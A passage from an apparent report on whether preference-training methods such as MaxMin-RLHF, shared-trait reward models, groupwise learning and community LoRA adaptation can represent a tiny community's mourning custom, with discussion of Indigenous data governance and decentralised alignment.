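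The question of influence has no statistical answer. Ferrara and colleagues designed a version of DPO that removes raters' biases towards some feature of an answer, such as its length. They prove that a developer can learn from the votes how raters' biases differ, but not whether a leaning that all raters share is a bias or a real preference. The developer has to decide that, and also which features to treat as biases. A developer who included "leaves out the name" among those features would discount the community's choices, while another developer could use the same data to give them extra weight.

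If a member wants her own notices to follow the custom, the model only needs to have learned the custom accurately, because it can follow it for her without following it for everyone else. Asking the model not to name the community's dead to anyone requires influence over what it writes for other people. If a majority firmly opposes that request, the community would need more than half of the total weight.

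## Can separate reward models represent a small group, and how much data do they need?

A pooled reward model gives each notice a single score, so giving the community's preferences more weight means giving other people's less. A developer can avoid this conflict, at least while learning what people want, by fitting a separate reward model to each group. The name-free notice can then score high in the community's reward model and low in everyone else's. But each reward model needs enough comparisons to train on, and a very small community has few people to supply them.

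### Sorting raters into groups

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, can work without a record of which group each rater belongs to. It only needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. The developer chooses a number of groups, starts with that many reward models, and repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

1. Calculate how probable each rater's choices are under each reward model, and assign her to the one that makes them most probable.
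2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

In a test with 60 simulated raters, half from each of two groups, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

The developer then trains one policy for everybody. At each step, the algorithm calculates the average score that each group's reward model gives the policy's current answers. It then updates the policy to raise the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a different group now has the lowest average, the next update favours that group, in keeping with maximin.

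GPT-4 judged the result the same way it had judged the pooled models. By the minority's preferences, the new answers beat the original model's 60.0 percent of the time after MaxMin training, against 45.1 percent after training with the 10:1 pooled reward model. By the majority's preferences, they won 57.5 percent of the time with MaxMin and 55.1 percent with the pooled model, so MaxMin improved results for the minority without making them worse for the majority.

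However, MaxMin apparently learned its separate reward models from groups of equal size, while the pooled model had ten majority raters for each minority rater. A pooled model trained on equal groups reached 52.0 percent for the same minority, so nearly half of the 15-point gain may come from having more of the minority's data rather than from separating the models. With only 50 prompts, the remaining eight points could be due to chance.

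### What happens when the group is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment to test MaxMin with much smaller minorities. They found that the minority needed a share of about 20 percent to come close to parity with the majority.

The reason is that each reward model learns only from its own group. Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the answer. If group $u$ supplies $N_u$ comparisons, the error in its estimated weights is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most roughly

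$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Cutting the group's comparisons to a quarter doubles the possible error. The formula contains the number of comparisons and not the group's share, so 20 percent is not a universal threshold. A group with 0.1 percent of a dataset 200 times as large would supply just as many comparisons.

With MaxMin, errors in a small group's reward model can harm everyone. If the smallest group is also the worst served, MaxMin updates the policy for all users using the reward model trained on the least data. In the film-review test with a 1 percent minority, the majority's average score was 0.445 under MaxMin, compared with 0.848 when the researchers trained on the groups' true preferences.

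The algorithm also has to identify the worst-served group correctly. In the guarantee that Mukherjee and colleagues prove, the number of comparisons this takes can grow as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly that group stands apart from the others. Halving $\Delta$ would then require 16 times as many comparisons.

More comparisons can't establish how one group's scores relate to another's. Suppose the community's reward model gives the notice without the name 2 points and the notice with the name 0, while everyone else's reward model does the opposite. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, MaxMin omits the name half the time, and each group averages 1 point. If the developer adds 1 point to both of the community's scores, they fit the data exactly as well, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. But the community now looks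 better off, so MaxMin omits the name only a quarter of the time. If the developer adds 2 points instead, MaxMin never omits it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that this problem is general. Under weak conditions, a weighted sum of the groups' scores, possibly with a constant added, is the only way of combining them that always gives the same result for every set of scores consistent with the data. Maximin does not have this property. A developer can still use it by choosing a zero point for each group, but the choice affects which group counts as worst off. A natural zero is the score of the starting model's answers. If the starting model always names the dead, every group starts at zero, and any move towards the name-free notice makes the rest of the world the worst-off group, so MaxMin would leave the name in.

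### Borrowing from other groups

Fully separate reward models waste data, because the community's own reward model would have to learn even what makes a good recipe from its members' comparisons alone. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore split each group's weights into a shared part and a part of its own:

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

The matrix $B$ describes $K$ traits that people may care about, such as brevity or correctness, and the developer estimates it from everyone's comparisons. The vector $w_u$ records how much group $u$ cares about each trait. GPT-2, the small language model behind the film-review test, represents a text with 768 numbers, so a fully separate reward model of this kind has to learn 768 weights from its group. With two shared traits, it has to learn only two weights from the group.

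The researchers tested this with minorities as small as 1 percent. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted short, positive ones. In a school mathematics task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority about detailed, step-by-step explanation. The table gives the minority's average score, where higher is better.

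| Minority's share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true preferences gave the minority 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. Sharing traits closed almost half of the gap for the smallest minority in both tasks. In mathematics, MaxMin did better than sharing traits once the minority reached 15 percent, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own and gained less from traits shaped mostly by other people. MaxMin also scored higher in mathematics with a 1 percent minority than with a 5 or 10 percent minority, so results probably vary a lot between training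 runs.

These minorities are among the smallest in any experiment on feedback training, but 1 percent is still about 16,400 times the community's share of the world's population.

Mukherjee and colleagues also give an error bound for their method in which the size of the whole dataset replaces $N_u$. Taken literally, this bound can't be right, because it would guarantee an accurate reward model even for a group that supplied no comparisons, when nothing in the data would determine that group's own weights. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each rater her own weights and has a bound that separates the two sources of error. The error in the shared part shrinks as everyone's comparisons accumulate, while the error in a rater's own weights shrinks only with the comparisons she makes herself. Sharing therefore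 reduces the number of comparisons a group has to supply, but the group still has to supply some.

### When nobody else has the norm

Sharing works best for preferences that are a new mixture of common ones. A community that likes formal, brief and religious notices could get an accurate reward model from a few comparisons, because millions of other people like at least one of those things. But sharing doesn't help the model learn the community's custom about the dead, because only members' comparisons contain information about it.

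The shared traits may also leave out what matters to a very small group. The developer chooses the number of traits, and training finds the ones that best fit everybody's comparisons. A trait that matters to one person in 1.6 million barely improves the overall fit. In the theory behind SharedRep-RLHF, a group's weights are never negative and add up to one, so its score for an answer is a weighted average of the traits' scores. If every trait gives the notice with the name a higher score, no mixture of them can score the name-free notice higher.

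Park and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that raters' preferences are diverse enough to provide information about every dimension of the shared part. A random rater pool would almost certainly break this assumption for the dimension that concerns names of the dead. They also describe adding a new user later by freezing the shared part and fitting only her weights. If the frozen part doesn't represent whether a notice names a recently dead member of the community, the reward model would not learn the custom even from thousands of our rater's comparisons.

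If the shared part does register it, she and her neighbours need little data. Suppose the reward model already represents what makes a good notice and has to learn only how much higher members score the name-free version. If they choose that version 90 percent of the time, its true lead is 2.2 points, and an estimate from 100 comparisons would fall within about 0.65 points of the true lead 95 percent of the time. Fifty members could supply those comparisons by making two each. The amount of data needed therefore depends less on the size of the community than on how much of its preference the model can already represent.

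If groups have no traits in common, SharedRep-RLHF reduces to MaxMin, and each group's reward model learns only from that group's own comparisons.

### Groups that the developer names in advance

A developer who already knows about the community doesn't need an algorithm to discover it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, published in October 2026, introduces Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, in which the developer lists the groups before training starts. The groups can overlap, so our rater can count as a member of the community, a woman and a person over 60 at once. Treating every combination of groups separately would avoid the overlap, but 20 groups could produce over a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

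The method works on one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers. For each group, it keeps a weight and a set of probabilities for the answers. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the probabilities of all her groups according to their weights. She compares two answers, and for every group she belongs to, the algorithm makes the one she chose more likely and the one she rejected less likely. A group's weight rises when its probabilities would have done better than the mixture. The finished policy averages the policies from all the rounds and gives a new user the answers that fit her combination of groups.

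The guarantee covers every named group at once. It limits how strongly a group could prefer some other fixed choice of answers to the ones it gets, measured as the chance that the alternative wins a comparison minus the chance that it loses. If there are $T$ randomly sampled users and group $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of them, the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T p_k}}$$

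The developer can expect $Tp_k$ comparisons from the group. The table shows, for groups of different sizes, how many people a developer would have to sample at random to expect 1,000 comparisons from the group if each person makes one comparison.

| Group | Share of population | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person in five | 20% | 5,000 |
| One person in 100 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 5,000 people in a country of one million | 0.5% | 200,000 |
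| 5,000 people in Brazil | 0.002% | 43 million |
| 5,000 people in the world | 0.00006% | 1.64 billion |

A developer can't feasibly sample 1.64 billion people to reach 1,000 members of the community, so it would have to recruit members directly. The algorithm allows this because it doesn't need to know how common each group is. The guarantee would still hold for the community if the recruits were a random sample of it. But 1,000 recruits would be a fifth of the community, and their feedback would cover only one prompt. The guarantee doesn't carry over to other prompts, and a notice for a fisherman is a different prompt from a notice for a teacher.

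Even 1,000 comparisons guarantee very little. For two answers, two named groups (the community and everyone) and a guarantee that holds with 95 percent probability, the full formula gives a limit of about 0.79, so members might still prefer some alternative about 90 percent of the time. If all 5,000 members took part, the limit would be about 0.34. Lowering it to 0.1 would take roughly 55,000 members, eleven times the community's size.

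In practice the method does much better than its worst case. The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups by comparing each group's satisfaction with what it would have got from the best fixed choice for that group. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mixture of answers. The smallest group, people aged 45 and over, supplied only about 435 comparisons per run, too few for the formula to guarantee anything.

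Serving everyone a random coffee gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, also better than Nash learning. Training on the whole population had raised average satisfaction but moved the choice away from what several groups liked. In a second study, in which a language model playing different people gave the ratings, the new method scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random answers 1.74. The researchers chose the coffee groups after looking at some of the data and deliberately included groups with unusual preferences, so the gains may be larger than they would be for arbitrarily chosen groups. Even the smallest group made up 14 percent of the sample.

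The number of comparisons each group needs grows slowly as groups are added. If the developer named all of the world's roughly 7,000 language communities instead of one, each would need only about three times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. But if each community's share rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the total would be 21 million comparisons for one prompt.

### Inferring what kind of user someone is

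Other methods try to infer a user's preferences from a few of her earlier choices, so nobody has to name the groups. Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced one such method, variational preference learning, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). As *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains, a language model first turns each pair of answers the user has judged into numbers. A second network, the encoder, combines these pairs with her choices to produce a short numerical description of her and a measure of how uncertain that description is. The reward model then uses the description to score new answers, so it can give the same answer different scores for different people.

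The uncertainty lets the developer pick the most informative questions to ask a new user. Poddar and colleagues report that their models outperformed existing approaches by 10 to 25 percent in tests that included simulated robots and two language tasks. They also warn that comparisons don't show how one user's scale of scores relates to another's, which complicates training a single policy on many users' rewards.

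*PAL* (2024) describes each user as a weighted mixture of a fixed number of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences. The prototypes and the user's weights together determine her ideal point, and answers score higher the closer they are to it. Suitable weights can represent a user whose tastes lie between two prototypes, so she doesn't need her own reward model.

These methods could serve our rater's ordinary preferences well. If she likes short, formal answers, a few choices would show it, and the model would have learned from many other people who like them too. But her choices about recipes contain no information about mourning. Even if she had also chosen a death notice that left out the dead person's name, an encoder trained on other people would have learned to treat that choice as a sign of something more common, such as a taste for brevity or formality. The model might then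 give her shorter notices that still name the dead.

Individual inference has an advantage over named groups. The groupwise method gives the same probabilities to everyone with the same memberships, so a widow in the community who wants to write her husband's name would get the name-free notice. A method that learns from her own choices could give her a notice that includes his name.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues fit a set of reward functions without using group labels or rater identities. They fit the set so that, for each pair of answers, the fraction of functions that score one answer higher matches the fraction of raters who prefer it. If 30 percent of raters want the shorter answer, about 30 percent of the functions should score it higher, so the set preserves disagreement that an average would hide.

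With ten equally weighted functions, though, the smallest minority the set can represent is a tenth. Matching the 5,000 people's exact share would take 1.64 million functions. A set with no function for them would misstate their share by less than one part in a million, which no developer could detect. In the earlier example with an opposed majority, most choices of the name-free notice came from people outside the community, so a function that scores that notice higher might reflect those outsiders' occasional choices and get everything else about the community wrong.

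### How small groups get absorbed

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested sorting raters under favourable conditions in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters making 971 comparisons, with three equal groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The researchers sorted the raters into clusters, mainly by the wording and length of their chosen answers, and fitted a simple reward model to each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9 percent with a pooled model to 67.9 percent with separate models, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

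The clusters matched the true groups only partly, with an agreement score of 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers tried between two and six clusters and settled on three, the true number. They did not train a policy. They call two of the groups minorities, but each had 20 of the 60 raters, so the experiment can't show whether clustering would find a small group.

A calculation suggests that MaxMin usually wouldn't give a very small community its own reward model. Suppose three members are among 1,000 raters, and each makes 67 comparisons, the median in the Community Alignment Dataset, of which only one concerns a death notice. MaxMin assigns each rater to the reward model that gives her choices the highest probability. If a model that reflects the community's custom gives a member's choice on the death notice a probability of 90 percent and a rival gives it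 10 percent, the first model is ahead by a factor of nine. But if the rival gives her other 66 choices an average probability of 70 percent and the first model gives them 65 percent, the rival is ahead on those by a factor of about 130. MaxMin would then assign her to the rival, along with raters who share her preferences on other subjects, such as recipes.

The community probably wouldn't get its own reward model. With a fixed number of groups, fitting favours the divisions that reduce the total loss most. Giving the three members their own reward model would reduce the loss by about 6.6, or 2.2 for each of their comparisons about the dead. Splitting the other 997 raters in two would reduce it by 668, even if their average loss per comparison fell by only 0.01. Allowing more groups would mostly divide the majority more finely, for example into people who like bullet points and people who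 don't.

Sorting raters separately for each subject would help. If the algorithm used only comparisons about death notices, the members would stand out. But the developer would have to know that people differ about death notices, and would need several comparisons from each member to tell a custom from a mistake.

Absorption can also hide a group's errors in later tests. Once the three members are in a cluster of 400 people, a report on the worst-served cluster covers 397 other people as well. The reward model can have high accuracy for the cluster overall while getting all of the three members' death notices wrong.

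### Knowing who the user is

MaxMin trains one policy for everyone, so it needs no information about the person asking. Any method that gives a group's members different answers from other users does need such information. The groupwise method requires each user's group memberships both during training and afterwards, and its paper suggests that custom instructions, settings and stored memory could provide them.

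Guessing membership works badly for very small groups. Suppose a classifier recognised 99 percent of the community's members and wrongly flagged one outsider in 1,000. Applied to the whole world, it would find 4,950 members and flag 8.2 million other people, so only about one flagged person in 1,660 would belong to the community. The same classifier would be very useful for a group that made up 10 percent of the population, because more than 99 percent of the people it flagged would be members.

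Guessing about users is also intrusive. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer political views, health conditions and other sensitive facts from seemingly harmless style preferences. She wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what a model has learned about them.

Alternatively, the member can tell the model that she belongs to the community. This is more accurate and gives her more control, but it weakens the case for a separate reward model. If she has to state her membership anyway, she could write "do not name people who have died in the past year" in her settings. A model that follows instructions well would then follow her preference without any comparisons from her community. A reward model is more useful for preferences that are hard to put into words, such as which ways of referring to the dead sound respectful and which sound evasive.

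### One answer for everyone

A developer can use separate reward models to learn that the community wants one thing and the rest of the world another, but has to decide some other way which preference to follow when everyone must get the same answer, as in reports of the ferry accident.

Gârbacea argues that developers should personalise behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, format and level of detail, but keep factual accuracy, safety information and content that could harm third parties the same for everyone. A member's own death notice falls mostly in the first group. The ferry report is about facts and affects third parties, so it belongs in the second, but that doesn't decide the case, because either choice hurts somebody in the dead man's family. Gârbacea recommends setting the limits of personalisation through open deliberation that people can contest.

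Shirali and colleagues think a single policy is also needed when the developer can't tell what type of user is asking, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. They recommend maximising the average of the groups' rewards, weighted by group size, and say any other weighting needs a strong justification. With accurate reward models for both sides, this average would at least reflect how strongly the community feels. But as with Harsanyi's equal weighting, strong feelings would rarely outweigh a united majority.

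Shirali and colleagues also show that a developer can't easily skip the reward models and train a policy for everyone directly, as DPO does. They prove that if every type of rater judges every pair of answers, a direct method can find the best average policy given unlimited data, but only by learning from judgements on which all the types agree. It would have to discard every case in which the community chose the notice without the name and the others chose the notice with it. To use those disagreements efficiently, a developer has to train separate reward models, which takes more computation and storage.

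## Can a community adapt a model of its own?

A developer has to choose between the community and the rest of the world only when both use the same model. If only the 5,000 used a model, they would supply all the comparisons, and no outside majority could outweigh them. They couldn't afford to pre-train one, but they could use local adaptation, which is further training or configuration of an existing model by or for one community. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues that a cultural community is a practical unit for local adaptation. A universal standard hides differences between peoples, while a model for each person often needs a lot of data from that person, and a new user has provided none.

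### Descriptions, added weights and local comparisons

The cheapest method is to write a page about the community, including its mourning custom, and add that page to every request. This works with any model that follows instructions and requires no training. But the page can't convey preferences that members find hard to put into words, such as which ways of referring to the dead sound respectful.

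To teach a model preferences like these, the community needs a model whose weights are public, or a company willing to do the training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the training cheap by leaving the original weights alone and adding a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's existing tables of numbers, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. $B$ has $d$ rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $d$ is 4,096 and $r$ is 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The community can store the correction as a small separate file and switch it on or off.

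The correction can come from example texts, comparisons or both. Suppose fifty members each make 20 comparisons of death notices and choose the name-free version 90 percent of the time. If the model already represents what makes a good notice, these 1,000 comparisons would measure how strongly members prefer the name-free version to within about 0.2 points of score. With the weak penalty used in earlier examples, the formula for the trained policy gives odds of 3.5 billion to one in favour of the name-free notice if the base model was equally likely to write either, and about 3,500 to one if the base model wrote a name-free notice only once in a million attempts. Members can write the name-free notices themselves, so DPO doesn't depend on the base model producing any. They would need to use invented people in the other notice of each pair to keep the names they avoid out of the training data.

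At this scale, computing takes far less time than the human work. A modern graphics processor can train a model of three billion weights on 1,000 comparisons of 500-word answers, in one pass, in a few minutes. Making those comparisons would take the members 33 hours in total, at two minutes each. Someone with the right skills would also have to prepare the data, run the training and test the result.

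### What experiments on online communities found

In *ComPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of preference training for communities. They collected 1.37 million comparisons from 187 subreddits. They treated one comment as preferred to another on the same post if it came later but got at least twice as many upvotes. They then used LoRA and DPO to train Llama-2 7B, a model with seven billion weights, with the subreddit's name in front of each post. The model therefore learned to link each name with a set of preferences, without being given any description of the community.

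GPT-4 judged which answers would get more upvotes in each subreddit. The table shows how often it chose answers from the model given the correct subreddit name over answers from a model trained without names. It also shows how often GPT-4 chose answers written with a wrong name over answers written with the correct one.

| Topic | Training comparisons | Right name beats no name | Wrong name beats right name |
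|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 232,306 | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 160,854 | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 28,645 | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 242,485 | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 706,981 | 55.0% | 46.1% |

Human judges preferred the version with names 46.5 percent of the time and the version without them 37.1 percent. The gap was widest for the Conservative subreddit, at 50.6 to 27.6 percent. But only 58 percent of these judges used the subreddit at least occasionally, and those who weren't already part of it browsed its posts for five to ten minutes before judging.

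Training the model to imitate popular comments, with the subreddit's name attached, made little difference on most topics. The gains appeared when the model also learned from comparisons. A subreddit supplied about 7,300 comparisons on average. Fifty members could match that with about 147 each, which is a lot of work but not impossible. However, the model can't infer a community's preferences from a name it never saw in training, and Kumar and colleagues leave open how to serve a new community and how much data it would need.

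More recently, in *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) trained added weights for IBM's Granite 4.1, a model with three billion weights, on data from 112 subreddits about life in cities. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, fell by 16 to 34 percent, depending on how they divided users into communities. But it also fell by 22 percent when they trained on the same kind of text without saying which community it came from. About two-thirds of the best result therefore came from learning how people write on these forums in general.

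The adapted replies differed only modestly between communities. A classifier trying to identify which of ten communities a reply was written for scored at most 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for guessing. The other measures cover wording, topics and sentiment, so a model could do well on all of them and still break a taboo on naming the dead. The average subreddit had about 2,700 active users, fewer than the 5,000, but the researchers trained only on the ten largest communities under each division.

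### Learning a language is easier to test than following a custom

Most projects with real peoples have tried to make computers handle their language. The best known is by Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how the station wanted to transcribe recordings of elders but had few people who could do it. It asked Māori groups to record themselves reading sentences aloud and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had supplied 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used these recordings to adapt an open model from the Mozilla Foundation, and the adapted model recognised Māori speech with 86 percent accuracy. The station also built a tool that corrects learners' pronunciation and a synthetic voice, but the voice wasn't good enough to release.

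Half of the 5,000 would have to take part to match that number of volunteers. Fifty members could record the same 310 hours, but each would have to read aloud for more than six hours. Data from a related language can reduce the work. A researcher from the Cook Islands started from the Māori data and reached about 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. The technologist Jason Edward Lewis told the Pulitzer Center that most other communities are too small to repeat Te Hiku's success.

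Sámi developers in Norway have relied more on rules that linguists write by hand. South Sámi has only 300 to 500 speakers and about two million words of digital text. Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethical Question*, report that this is enough text for rule-based spelling tools and translation but far too little for a language model. The smallest collection they knew of that had been used to build a usable language model was Icelandic, with 2.7 billion words. Much of the South Sámi text also comes from people who learned the language at school for a few hours a week, and 13 percent of its sentences contain misspelled words.

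In a 2023 test, a neural translation system reversed the central message of a news report about a protest against wind farms when translating it into South Sámi. The report said that the Norwegian government had violated human rights, but the translation made the government look like it was helping. Current systems may do better.

They also give a rare example of the difference between knowing a language and answering as its speakers would want. When asked in English where the South Sámi area is, ChatGPT named regions of Norway and Sweden. They argue that an answer for South Sámi people should mention the reindeer-herding districts, the dialects and how harshly both states treated the language. ChatGPT's answer would still have been an outsider's even if it had been translated perfectly.

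The Guarani Mbya project in Brazil involved a community even smaller than the 5,000 people. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from IBM Research and the University of São Paulo worked with a high school on Indigenous land where about 1,500 people live. Over 14 workshops in 2023, students tried a writing assistant with a dictionary, word prediction and basic translation. The translator, which the team built by retraining a German–English system on 3,155 sentence pairs, was of limited use to the students.

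Adding verses from a Guarani Mbya translation of the New Testament to the training data improved the translations but also introduced unwanted content. Fourteen of 300 test sentences came out with possible traces of the Bible. One, about a hunter who had killed three tapirs, was translated as saying he had "killed three of the jesus". Missionaries produced much of the available translated text for many small languages, so training a model to handle such a language can also introduce the missionaries' religion into its output. Pinhanez and colleagues advised against releasing this version widely and left the final decision to the communities.

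After four months, the community became worried about exposing its language and culture to the internet. It had gotten high-speed internet only a year before. The community asked the team to stop while it discussed what to do. The team suspended the writing assistant and moved on to Nheengatu, a language with about 20,000 speakers.

In these projects, researchers could compare a transcript or translation with a correct one. A test of the mourning custom would need members to judge notices. It would also need to include cases where the custom is easy to miss, such as a school newsletter about a concert that took place before one of the singers died. Tukaki (2026), in *Māori-Led AI*, reports on a partnership that aims to make tikanga, the Māori system of customary norms, central to AI. That aim is closer than speech recognition to what the 5,000 want.

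### Who controls the data?

If the 5,000 are an Indigenous people, an agreement between a developer and a few members may not be enough. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, recognises a people's right to control its cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. It also calls on states to provide redress when someone takes a people's cultural property without its free, prior and informed consent. This means the people agree without pressure, before the work starts, and with an understanding of what they are agreeing to. The declaration mainly addresses states and isn't a binding treaty, so it doesn't by itself oblige an AI company to seek consent.

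Two sets of principles are more specific about data. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, short for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, the community in our example would own the comparisons collectively, decide who may use them, be able to see them and hold the files itself. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They cover whether the community gains from the use of its data as well as whether it agreed to that use.

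Ordinary feedback training fits these principles badly. Our rater can agree to sell her own judgements, but the custom they reveal belongs to everyone who follows it. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) similarly points out that some peoples regard their language and its uses as something they own, and criticises developers for treating language as data and overlooking the people who speak it.

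In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, last revised in June 2026, the First Peoples' Cultural Council (a public body in British Columbia), the Endangered Languages Project and the researcher Aidan Pine set out their concerns about AI. They describe online sellers offering AI-generated vocabulary books full of false information under the names of invented authors. They also say that Meta built synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages in Canada from scraped recordings and released the voices without the speakers' knowledge. One fear they report, that people will use AI to imitate the voices of members who have died, is close to our community's custom.

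They want companies to leave ownership of data and models entirely with the community and to keep seeking its consent, so that it can change its mind later. Added weights suit this demand better than a pooled reward model, because the developer can delete one file if the community withdraws. Removing a community's influence from a general model is much harder, and Kumar and colleagues warn that there may be no way to make a trained model unlearn preferences from comments that people later delete.

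Te Hiku wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. It allows access only to organisations that respect Māori values, stay within the consent given and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. As of 2022, no other organisation had used the licence, and it was unclear whether Te Hiku could enforce it. Wiechetek and colleagues doubt that companies that already ignored copyright will respect the licence. They also think it makes legitimate open-source work harder, because each user has to contact a small team. In June 2026, Husband's *Digital Colonisation 2.0* reported Māori experts' warnings that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections.

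### Choosing to stay out

A community may not want any model to learn its language or customs. The Guarani Mbya community stopped a project it had invited, even though the team had consulted it throughout. In a different kind of case, *Can small language models revitalize Indigenous languages?* (Tanner and Kerry, 2025) reports that the translation company Lionbridge offered Te Hiku $45 an hour to help transcribe Māori recordings. Te Hiku refused because it thought only the Māori people should profit from their language.

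A developer that finds no members of a community in its data therefore can't assume it should collect data from them. It has to ask first and accept a refusal. Tanner and Kerry point out that a community that refuses also gives up translation and editing tools. Outsiders can still use a general model to generate text about the community, including its dead, but the model will have less information about what the community's members want.

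The 5,000 could also agree to part of the process. They might publish one sentence asking models not to name people who have recently died, and keep their stories, recordings and comparisons private. A developer could then respect the custom in ordinary notices without a large dataset.

### The case for decentralised alignment

Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, want communities to control the training, not only contribute data. They argue that whoever decides which answers count as helpful or harmful also decides which views a model spreads. If a company invites more groups to give feedback but keeps that power, the groups still depend on the company. Peter and Devlin build on Kush Varshney's proposal for a library of added weights, in which each file represents one community's preferences and anyone can attach it to a shared base model.

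One use Peter and Devlin imagine is a video game with characters from a particular people. That community would train the weights that shape how the characters speak, license the weights to the studio and withdraw the licence if the story became insulting. Members who disagreed with the result could form a subgroup and train their own. For a chatbot that advises voters, though, Peter and Devlin prefer a shared model under public oversight, because separate models for each party could deepen political divisions.

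The argument is strongest where a community's choice mainly affects its own members or how others portray them. The cases are fictional, and Peter and Devlin call for tests of whether communities can produce model weights they find acceptable. They also accept that many communities lack the money, time and skills, and that some would use this freedom to promote violence. Someone outside those communities would then have to set limits.

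### Where a local model falls short

A few thousand local comparisons can teach a model a narrow custom more easily than they can change its broader outlook. In earlier experiments with reward models, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of a difference in values inherited from pre-training. The adapted model might therefore leave out the teacher's name and still write about grief in a way that members find foreign. The community also inherits whatever data its base model was trained on. Tanner and Kerry note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, disclosed little about its data, so outsiders can't tell whether the data include Indigenous material or whether anyone consulted the peoples concerned.

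The set of names covered by the custom changes about forty times a year as people die, and again as each year of mourning ends, so trained weights can't keep up. The model would have to get the names of those who have died from the request or from a current list. A short program that checked each draft against such a list would be more reliable than training, much as hand-written rules work better for South Sámi than neural networks do, but the community would have to be willing to keep the list.

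The added weights also work only with the base model they were trained with. When a better base model comes out, the community has to train and test again or stay with the old one. If only one member understands the system and that person moves away, it may stop working.

Changing a model's weights can also make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if all the new examples are harmless, because the change affects every answer. The measures Ghaffari and colleagues used don't cover this, and Kumar and colleagues leave ensuring the safety of personalised models to future work. A community could test the model with the same dangerous requests before and after training, but few groups of 5,000 have the skills to write such a test and fix any problems.

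Local training doesn't settle who speaks for the community. The First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors ask companies how they check that the speakers they work with have the authority to share what belongs to the whole community. Even a fair sample of members would repeat the averaging problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a fifth of the community prefer to use the names of their dead, and everyone picks the version they prefer 90 percent of the time. The name-free notice then wins 74 percent of the comparisons, and the weak penalty turns this into odds of about 35,000 to one in its favor. A widow who wants to write her husband's name would be outvoted as badly as the community was in everyone else's model, unless the community's model also followed her own instructions.

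People outside the community would still use the general model. A journalist abroad who asked it about the ferry accident would still get the dead man's name, and the journalist's report would still reach people in the community on their phones. Members might also use the local model less than its builders hope, because the assistant already on their phones is easier to reach. The couple who run Te Hiku expected this for their language tools. They told the Pulitzer Center that they would eventually have to work with the large technology companies to put Māori on everyone's phone.

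## Do public constitutions and deliberation hear small communities?

Strangers will keep asking general models about the community's 5,000 members, so the community has an interest in the constitutions those models follow. One sentence in a constitution about mourning customs could apply to every user. Developers have sometimes asked the public to help with these documents, mostly by having people vote on proposed rules, while other researchers have tried discussion. Voting puts such a small community at a disadvantage, but a few members might be able to persuade everyone else in a discussion.

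### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

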